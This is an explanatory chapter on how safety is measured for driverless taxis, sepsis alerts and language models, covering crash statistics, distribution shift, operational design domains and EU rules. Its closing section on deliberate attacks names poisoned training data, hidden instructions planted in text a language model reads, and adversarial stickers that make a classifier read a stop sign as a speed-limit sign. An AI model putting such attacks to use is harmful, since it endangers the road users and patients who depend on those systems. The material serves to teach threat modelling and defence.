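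Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made this kind of calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, they calculated that a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. This would take a hundred test cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the required mileage by more than half. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

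| Limit to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| EU indicative figure, at 30 km/h | 560 million | 880 million |
| US human average used by Kalra and Paddock | 275 million | 435 million |

Other researchers replied that nobody approves a car on mileage alone. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which combines earlier evidence with observed driving and is meant never to overstate safety. If design reviews and simulation make an assessor 90 percent sure that the true rate is at most a tenth of the EU figure, the assessor then assumes the worst about the other 10 percent, that the rate lies just above the limit. About 8 million hours without a death would then be enough for 95 percent confidence, instead of 30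 million. This reduction depends entirely on the initial 90 percent, and an assessor who trusts a poor simulation will reach the wrong conclusion after fewer hours of driving.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo reports on its Safety Impact page that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The totals include every such crash in which something struck a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault.

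The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, leaving out freeways because its cars have driven few miles there. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes. It also adds injury crashes that people never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

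The choice of streets for the benchmark matters more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 for Phoenix. Its San Francisco cars had 0.67, a reduction of 90 percent. Against the Phoenix benchmark, the same rate would be a reduction of 66 percent. Either benchmark supports the case that Waymo's cars crash less than local drivers, but the exact percentage depends on which one is used.

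Human taxi drivers would be the closest match to the EU's "comparable transportation services". Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers because no public source gives both crash and mileage data for taxis across a wide range of crash outcomes. It also lacks mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so its record cannot directly show whether its cars meet the UN standard.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers. Companies have to report minor incidents that human drivers would ignore, so its researchers read 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in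 the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction for all crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where there was little data and Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher.

The close agreement on injury crashes is good evidence, because the IIHS made its own judgements about which crashes to count. It still relied on crash reports that companies file and on mileage that Waymo publishes by choice. Other operators do not publish their mileage, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This method works for every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers. David Harkey,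 the president of the IIHS, considers these data too poor to track safety if driverless fleets grow much larger.

Waymo's data provide much less evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. It groups them with serious-injury crashes, and in that combined category it had about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The count may be incomplete, because Waymo leaves a crash out of the category until it obtains the police report.

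At 30 kilometres an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 14.6 million hours, about half the driving time needed to show that the EU figure is met. If nobody had died in any of those crashes, the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the EU figure. The record is therefore still too short to confirm that Waymo meets the EU figure, and the large fall in serious injuries is only indirect evidence. Most things that prevent serious injuries, such as keeping to the speed limit, should also prevent deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion.

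Waymo also cites its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. These simulations can show that the software avoids deaths that humans cause, but not whether it would cause deaths that human drivers would not.

### "Safer on average, therefore acceptable"

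Figures like Waymo's support a simple argument, which engineers call positive risk balance:

1. The system does less harm per mile than the people who now drive on the same roads.
2. Its future miles will be as safe as its past ones, and they will replace human driving.
3. Only the total amount of harm matters, whoever suffers it and however it happens.
4. Society already accepts the harm that human drivers do.
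5. It should therefore accept the smaller harm from the system.

The evidence for the first premise is strong for injuries on surface streets in a few US cities. It does not cover snow, which those cities rarely see, or roads that Waymo has not mapped. Quartz (2026) lists the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads among the limits analysts see in the data.

Society does not accept all the harm that drivers do, since it prosecutes drunk and reckless ones. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner therefore reject a national death rate as a sufficient target. They want a like-for-like comparison with human drivers in the area where the car will operate, and they mention stricter options, such as comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers or aiming for no crashes that are its own fault. Waymo agrees that a national average is the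 wrong benchmark, and its injury crash rate is low enough to meet a stricter one. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the local average, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent below theirs.

Waymo also cites a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared it with human drivers of recent car models. Newer cars have better safety equipment and fewer claims, but Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims. The comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for the state of the drivers.

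Average risk can fall while one group becomes worse off. If a taxi protected its passengers well but often failed to detect people in wheelchairs, total injuries could drop while wheelchair users faced more danger than before. They would have gained nothing from the change and never agreed to it. For this reason, Koopman and Wagner ask for the safety target to include how risk is distributed. The EU's Regulation includes a version of this requirement, under which protecting people inside the vehicle must not take priority over protecting people outside it.

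Waymo's data show no sign of such a shift onto pedestrians as a whole. Its taxis had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected from human drivers, and injury crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists fell by over 80 percent. The published data do not separate out wheelchair users or children, so a small group could still be worse off. The smallest significant reduction was 48 percent, in front-to-rear collisions. These made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In some of them, people may have driven into taxis that braked when a human would not have, but the totals do not show who hit whom.

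**New kinds of error.** A driverless car may make mistakes that no learner driver would make, such as treating a person lying in the road as debris. Many people would find such a death harder to accept than one caused by a moment's inattention. Someone who judges the cars by their average safety can reply that deaths in ordinary crashes matter just as much, and that keeping the cars off the road to prevent a few strange deaths would allow a larger number of ordinary ones. This reply is strong if the statistics already include the strange errors.

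The reply is weaker for errors that have not happened yet. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but the cars in a fleet share software, so a bad update could put the same fault into thousands of them overnight. A calculation that treats crashes as independent events does not account for this. The fault also could not be predicted from miles driven without incident before the update, however many there were.

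**Changing software.** Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software on several generations of hardware. The company pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it notes that researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. The pooled data are a fair measure of the service's record so far, but they are weaker evidence about a newly released version.

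Keeping one software version unchanged long enough to test it on the road is hardly practical. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet covered about 100 million miles in the next six months. At that pace, it would need almost three years without a death or a software change to demonstrate the EU figure, and the company would have to withhold improvements from its passengers throughout.

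A lower crash rate per mile means fewer crashes only if people do not travel many more miles. When Waymo's taxis replace human-driven cars, they would have to drive more than five miles for each mile replaced before injury crashes increased. But a taxi ride adds some crash risk from the first mile if it replaces a train journey or a trip that nobody would have made. Waymo is therefore wrong to answer that total driving would have to grow by over 80 percent to cancel the benefit.

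Waymo states that its crash comparison is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety, although its defenders sometimes draw that conclusion from it. To establish that level, Waymo relies on checks before each release and on a safety case. Because nobody can have enough crash data before the first cars are deployed, Koopman and Wagner would base the decision to deploy on engineering rigour, a practicable amount of testing and a sound safety culture, with a firm commitment to act on how the cars perform afterwards.

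More miles of driving will not settle whether a particular group may bear more risk so that others bear less, because that is a question of values. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, collects industry definitions of safety. One, from a white paper by several car and technology companies, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The companies' main goal was fewer crashes than an average driver, and Koopman and Widen observe that the link between this goal and the definition needs clarifying. A lower average crash rate is a good reason to permit a service, and probably a necessary condition, but it does not settle how the risk may be distributed.

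### Why medical AI rarely has a number to meet

No equivalent of 10⁻⁷ exists for a sepsis alert, partly because deaths are hard to attribute. A healthy pedestrian killed by a taxi would otherwise have lived, whereas many patients with sepsis die even with prompt treatment. If the alert does not go off and the patient dies, nobody can be sure that an earlier warning would have saved them. A nurse may also have noticed the illness first, or ignored an alert that did go off.

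Lowering the alert's threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms, so a limit on missed cases alone would push vendors towards alerts that go off too often. The number of false alarms a ward can tolerate depends on its staffing, so a limit that suits one hospital may not suit another. ISO 14971 avoids setting a limit by leaving the criteria to the manufacturer, but this means that two vendors can accept different risks for the same purpose.

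Sepsis is common enough to avoid the problem of rare events that makes the taxi's statistics so demanding. A hospital would need about 60 cases in a row without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that an alert misses fewer than one case of sepsis in twenty. A large hospital might see that many in a few weeks. Most alerts would fail a test this strict, but researchers can test them against a more realistic target with a few hundred cases.

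The FDA already sets numerical accuracy requirements for some devices. One is the integrated continuous glucose monitor, which can send readings to an insulin pump. Its maker must show, with 95 percent confidence, that more than 87 percent of readings across the measuring range are within 20 percent of the laboratory value. Further requirements cover low and high blood sugar, where a wrong dose of insulin does most damage. Such requirements are workable because a blood test gives the correct value within minutes. Doctors often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so before setting similar requirements for a sepsis alert, regulators would have to fix a definition of sepsis and a time by which the alert must go off.

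A useful target for a sepsis alert would set at least a minimum share of cases caught in time and a maximum number of false alarms for each real case, and would apply to each group of patients separately. Suppose staff without the alert catch 80 percent of cases in time. The alert raises this to 90 percent for most patients, but staff come to rely on it, and the share falls to 60 percent for people whose medicines suppress the immune system, who may not run a fever. Among 1,000 cases, 100 of them in immunosuppressed patients, staff now catch 870 instead of 800, but 20 more immunosuppressed patients go without early treatment. With a minimum for each group, the hospital would see this and could switch the alert off for those patients and watch them more closely.

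## Robustness: working when conditions change

A system can meet its target on average and still fail in particular conditions or for particular patients, so the target must specify the conditions in which the system has to meet it. Robustness must also be defined for specified conditions. A system is robust over a range of conditions C, at a level m, if its performance is at least m in every condition in C.

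A robust system performs at the required level in every condition within a stated range, not just on average. Suppose a taxi's software detects 99 percent of pedestrians in dry weather and 60 percent in fog. If fog makes up 5 percent of its driving, the average is about 97 percent. If the required level is 95 percent, the software is robust only over a range that excludes fog.

Accuracy is performance on one test set, such as ten thousand photographs of streets, while reliability is performance over time without faults, such as a camera running for years without breaking down. A taxi with an accurate detector and a reliable camera can still miss people in fog if the test photographs showed only clear days. A claim of robustness is meaningful only with a stated range of conditions. A vendor who calls its sepsis alert robust might mean that it works when laboratory results are missing, in other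 hospitals, or for children, and each claim needs a different test.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can make a system much less useful even if the model's error rates stay the same.

A sepsis alert might have 80 percent sensitivity, meaning it flags 80 percent of patients who have sepsis, and 90 percent specificity, meaning it stays silent for 90 percent of those who don't. In a ward where 10 percent of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients include 100 cases. The alert flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900 patients, so 80 of its 170 alarms are correct, or 47 percent. If only 2 percent have sepsis, it flags 16 of the 20 cases and 98 of the other 980 patients, so 16 of its 114 alarms are correct, or 14 percent. Nurses then see about six false alarms for each real one, up from about one.

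A model's error rates usually change when conditions change. For example, a hospital may buy a new laboratory analyser that gives slightly different readings, or a new disease may raise pulse and temperature in patients who do not have the kind of infection the model was trained to recognise.

Covid-19 brought several such changes at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the hospitals' first Covid case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients, partly because they had cancelled planned surgery, but total alerts still rose by 43 percent. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not check how many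 alerts were correct, so it shows the extra burden on staff but not how far accuracy fell.

### Epic's sepsis model in other hospitals

Those alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version, released in 2018, before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

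Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. They used scores that the model had calculated every 15 minutes during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. The cases it flagged included 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated in time.

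Moving the model to a new hospital explains only part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but said the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

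These are results for a model that Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Three studies published in 2026 tested it:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same patients at four US health systems, with 227,091 hospital visits in all. Each system had adapted the new version to its own data.
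- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local retraining on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Clinicians did not see the scores.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system, also without showing clinicians the scores.

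| Test | Version | AUROC per visit | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, adapted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not adapted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

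The new version of the model beat the old one at all four health systems that ran both, but its results still vary a good deal from place to place. To flag 60 percent of cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first hospital had used the second's threshold, it would have missed more cases even with no fault in the software. The model did worse at the two large referral centres, where patients were sicker and more often developed sepsis after they arrived.

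Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate whole stays or individual scores. The AUROC of 0.86 in Boston treats each stay as one case and uses the highest score, which for patients with sepsis means the highest in the eight hours before it began. A nurse cannot pick out that score, because nobody knows in advance when those eight hours start. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Judging scores one by one also lowered the AUROC in the other two studies, but it stayed between about 0.75 and 0.86 for windows of 8 to 12 hours. The larger drop in Boston may be due partly to the lack of local training and partly to how the team averaged results over the stay.

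The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. The figure of 0.89 for Mass General Brigham uses the definition Epic trains the model on. With the same scores and patients, Dutta and colleagues found 0.94 under the definition for US hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three figures.

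None of these figures measures whether patients benefit. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that, in the four months after clinicians at one health system began to see the scores, deaths were 1.21 percent of hospital stays, compared with the 1.82 percent expected from earlier data. This is encouraging, but the patients were not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals in those months could account for some of the difference.

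### Street cameras in snow and fog

Camera software shows a similar weakness. In 2019 Claudio Michaelis and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested standard object detectors, programs that find and label things such as cars and people in a picture. They used software to add snow, fog, frost, blur and other disturbances, at five levels of severity, to three collections of photographs, including one of city streets. The detectors kept 30 to 60 percent of their original performance on the altered pictures, although a person would still recognise most of the scenes. Training on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings helped considerably, probably because it forced the detectors to rely more on shapes than on fine texture.

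The test isolates the effect of weather because the street and the people in it stay the same. But artificial snow only approximates real snow, which also settles on lenses and hides lane markings. The detectors are also old and worked from single pictures, whereas driverless taxis track objects over time, and many also carry radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The result supports testing each kind of weather separately, but it doesn't show how today's taxis perform in snow.

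### Setting the range for a taxi

A driverless car is designed to work within a range of conditions chosen by its manufacturer, called its operational design domain (ODD). Under the EU's 2022 Regulation, the conditions the car must be able to recognise include rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings, road type and, where it matters, geographical area. The European Commission also requires the car to notice when one of its ODD conditions no longer holds and to anticipate leaving its ODD.

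An operational design domain (ODD) is only useful if someone can check whether conditions fall within it. "No heavy rain" is open to interpretation, whereas "no more than 10 millimetres of rain an hour" gives testers a limit to test up to and the car a limit to detect. A narrow ODD makes robustness easier to demonstrate but the service less useful. If a taxi company in Glasgow excluded all rain, it could make its safety argument more easily, but customers would often be unable to get a taxi.

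A car can also make dangerous mistakes inside its ODD when every part is working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards, which arise when the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, the taxi might brake hard because its intact camera picks up a stop sign in an advertisement on the back of a bus. A broken camera cable, by contrast, is a malfunction and falls under functional safety. The European Commission calls the absence of unreasonable risk from design hazards like these "operational safety", and includes foreseeable errors by passengers and other road users.

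Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun or a reflection in a shop window, that could expose a weakness in the design. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car would behave dangerously in them. Engineers can redesign the car to deal with a known hazard, or remove the situation from the ODD. They must first find unknown hazards, through long test drives and simulations that vary traffic and weather. The aim is to reduce both groups of hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable.

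The EU's 2022 Regulation turns the ODD into scenarios. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable situations without particular danger, such as following a bus that slows for a stop. Critical scenarios call for emergency action, and include very unlikely events as well as conditions like heavy rain or sun glare. A third group covers component failures.

The Regulation sets exact limits for some critical scenarios. When another car cuts in and is 30 centimetres into the lane, the taxi must avoid hitting it if at least a set time remains before a collision. That limit is 1.64 seconds at a closing speed of 60 kilometres an hour and 1.41 seconds, or a gap of about 20 metres, at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second). At the lower speed, braking at the assumed 6 metres per second squared uses up 13.9²/(2 × 6), or about 16 metres, of the gap. The taxi would cover that distance in 1.16 seconds at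 its original closing speed, and reaction and brake build-up add 0.25 seconds. The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For a shuttle with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked hard, the limit is 3.05 seconds.

These limits apply in all weather. On packed snow, a car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 3.7 seconds. Driving more slowly is not enough by itself, because the time limit also shortens as the closing speed falls. To include snow in the ODD, the manufacturer would have to make the taxi react before the other car crosses the line, or justify different values with evidence that the risk is still reasonable. Leaving snow out is simpler, and because the limit is exact, the manufacturer has to decide before the first winter.

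### A situation nobody listed

Suppose the taxi is driving through its approved district on a dry afternoon and reaches a street flooded by a burst water main. The weather, road type and time of day are all within its ODD, but the manufacturer's scenario catalogue includes no flood without rain.

The European Commission requires the manufacturer to generate scenarios beyond those listed for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, using both expert analysis and recorded traffic, and to document its method. The manufacturer should also test values beyond those already found in databases. It therefore cannot simply answer that a flood was not on the list. Whether the flood was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. Perhaps nobody thought of a burst water main on that particular street, but water of unknown depth on a road is an obvious hazard. Broad categories of hazard therefore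 protect better than long lists of specific events.

A default rule also helps, such as treating anything unidentified as an obstacle. However, the taxi will then stop for steam and plastic bags, which the driver behind may not expect. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs can make such a rule more selective.

Engineers can estimate how much their catalogue is missing. Suppose a company has recorded 10,000 unusual encounters and sorted them into types, and 50 of the types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type at about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent. If hundreds of types had occurred only once, the catalogue would be less complete. The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones, so it no longer holds when the company expands to another city. It also counts harmless surprises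 along with dangerous ones.

### Setting the range for a medical system

The closest medical equivalent of the ODD is the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what a device is for, which patients it suits and who should operate it. The intended use is often much broader than an ODD. For example, "adults in hospital" covers both the emergency department and intensive care, but in the study at Mass General Brigham, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care for predicting sepsis within eight hours.

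Epic sets one precise limit, advising that scores from a patient's first hour are unreliable if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital, and the published figures do not apply to them. Hospitals that take blood samples faster will have fewer such patients, so how widely the alert works depends partly on how the hospital organises its laboratory.

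Manufacturers support a claim about the range with external validation, which means testing the model on patients from places that did not supply its training data. Performance can drop substantially in these tests. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports that models predicting deaths in intensive care lost about 6 to 11 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, when trained on one hospital's data and tested on another's. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* found that a model for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, also did worse when moved from American to European data. Hospitals differed in which laboratory results they recorded and how they documented care. Training on both sets of data together reduced the drop in performance.

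*From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that one successful outside test does not guarantee performance at the next hospital. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913, but calculated that a comparable model in a new setting would probably score between 0.660 and 0.983. A hospital that buys such a model based on the average could get an excellent tool or a poor one, and has to test it on its own patients to find out.

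Subgroup results show whether the range includes everyone in the intended use. In Boston, at a threshold of 25, Epic's model flagged 67 percent of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but 19 of 54 cases, or 35 percent, in patients under 34. The model ranked the younger patients by risk at least as well, but their scores were lower, so a single threshold for all ages missed most of their sepsis cases. With only 54 cases, the exact percentage is uncertain, and many subgroups that matter to doctors are even smaller.

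### What Article 15 requires

*Article 15* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from contact with people or other systems. For a sepsis alert, an error might be a nurse typing a temperature of 73 instead of 37, and an inconsistency might be two laboratories reporting the same substance in different units.

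Article 15 does not specify a range, so a vendor must decide which errors to test, how many, and how much performance its alert may lose before it can show that the alert is as resilient as possible. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, expects harmonised standards to cover the conditions in which providers measure robustness, but accepts that they may be unable to prescribe a measurement for every system.

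The Act also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A single figure would be of little use to a hospital if the model's AUROC ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 between sites. A vendor could report results for referral centres and community hospitals separately, which would show hospitals how accuracy varies between the two settings.

Systems that keep learning after release must also deal with feedback loops, which the Act describes as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Sepsis alerts are prone to them. Under the definition in the four-system study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and gave antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the record may show a case of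 sepsis. A model that learns from that record will treat the false alarm as correct.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this effect could have inflated their results. They found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely. Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn, but a vendor that retrains a fixed model every year on hospital records can create the same loop more slowly.

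### Language models and rewording

A general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has nothing like an ODD. People can type anything into it, so nobody can list the conditions it must handle. Researchers can still test a narrower property by changing a question in ways that should not affect the answer and counting how often the answer changes.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 6,232 descriptions of patients to change the patient's gender or tone, then asked five models whether the patient could stay at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. They counted the majority view of three physicians on the original text as correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.7 percent on the originals, slightly above individual physicians at 90.5 percent, but its score fell 10 points when the patient used more colourful language.

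A rewrite may accidentally change the medical content, since a patient who sounds desperate may really be sicker. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. On those cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all the rewrites and the worst-affected model lost 14.2, while the physicians' score barely changed. Selecting cases this way partly explains the physicians' stability, but it does not explain why the models changed their answers.

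Models can answer medical questions inconsistently even when given the evidence. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in opposite ways, such as whether it works or does not work. Another AI model judged that the two answers reached the same conclusion in 72.0 percent of pairs, compared with 76.2 percent when the researchers asked the identical question twice. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the randomness with which the models generate text. Framing added about four percentage points of disagreement, and more in long conversations where the user kept pressing one view.

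Accuracy scores can hide this instability. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Rewording the questions changed between 8 and 23 percent of their answers but had no detectable effect on their accuracy, because about as many wrong answers became right as right ones became wrong. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem, even though a patient's result could depend on how a doctor phrased the question.

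How often rewording a question changes the answer depends on the model. In *PSF-Med* (2026), the share of answers about medical images that changed after rewording ranged from 3.3 to 36.8 percent across models on the same questions, so developers can evidently reduce it. Extra training on medical text does not reliably do so. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that some specialised medical models were among the most stable and others were not. A model's confidence was also only weakly related to whether its answer would change, so a doctor cannot rely on it to identify unstable answers.

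The two studies of written questions tested models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may be more robust. Even a perfect score would show robustness only to the kinds of rewriting the researchers tried, not to a patient writing in two languages or leaving out the most important symptom.

A company that builds a medical product on a language model can define the range of conditions in which the product should work by restricting its task. The company might accept only set fields from the patient record, ask the model one fixed question about sepsis and limit use to adults on general wards. Testers could then vary each field, and repeat each case to measure how much the model's answers vary at random. The JRC expects the harmonised standards to apply to high-risk systems that contain a general-purpose model, so this product would face the same robustness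 requirements as any other sepsis alert. A doctor who describes the patient to an ordinary chatbot has no such assurance, because the chatbot's developer has not stated a range of medical conditions in which it works.

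## Deliberate attacks on AI models, and what defences guarantee

A hospital that tests a sepsis alert on its own patients, or a company that tests its taxi in fog, learns how often the system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker looks for the rare input that does make it fail, and then uses that input on purpose. The argument that a low error rate gives no protection against this runs as follows:

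1. An error rate is the share of wrong answers on inputs that arise by chance.
2. An attacker chooses the input.
3. Even an accurate learned model gives wrong answers to some inputs that look ordinary to a person.
4. Attackers can find such inputs by searching for them.
5. Once they have found one, they can use it again and again.
6. An attacker can therefore succeed nearly every time against a model that is almost never wrong.

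Suppose self-driving taxis misread one stop sign in 10,000. Random errors would be scattered over many cars and junctions. But if an attacker finds a pattern of stickers that causes the error and puts it on a sign, every taxi with the same software may misread that sign each time it passes.

Experiments strongly support the third premise. Critics usually challenge the fourth, because real attackers face practical and physical limits. A sticker has to work from changing distances and angles and in changing light, and the attacker rarely has a copy of the car's software. There are also easier ways to cause a crash, such as removing the sign, which would mislead human drivers too.

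The reply is right about the costs, but the average error rate is still not a measure of security. The reply only narrows the worst case from any possible input to the worst input that a plausible attacker could produce, so the designers have to say who that attacker is.

### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and has access to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attackers' goals into three groups: disrupting a service, making a model give wrong answers, and extracting private information. Disruption can be quite simple. An attacker who made a sepsis alert go off constantly could get the ward to switch it off.

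In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. An attacker might control some of the training data, the model's code, or only the street in front of the camera.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Use | Control of something the model senses or reads | Stickers on a stop sign |
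| Poisoned training data | Training | A way to add or change training examples | False medical articles on the web |
| Theft of the model or its data | Mostly use | Permission to query the model | Copying a vendor's sepsis model |
| Hidden instructions | Use | Control of text that a language model reads | A command inside a treatment guideline |

A precise threat model lets others check whether it applies to their own systems. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a study of attacks on how vehicles locate themselves, assumes that the attacker uses a roadside device and knows the vehicle's fixed route, as with an autonomous bus, and that the vehicle finds its position by lidar alone. A taxi that also uses satellite positioning and motion sensors doesn't fit those assumptions, so its maker cannot assume the attack would succeed at the same rate.

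### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. If x is the original input, y its correct label and f the model, an adversarial example is

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here δ is the change the attacker makes, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. The attacker adds a change no larger than ε, and the model's answer is no longer correct. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must equal a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 45".

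A very simple model shows why small changes can have large effects. It multiplies each number in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. In this example, the numbers run from 0 to 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.002, always in the direction that raises the total, raises it by about 3. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by less than 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this for small changes, which is why a model can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a much fainter, calculated pattern.

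### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues described the best-known physical attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, first posted in 2017 and presented in 2018. They put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign. Their classifier, a program that labels pictures of signs, misidentified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car.

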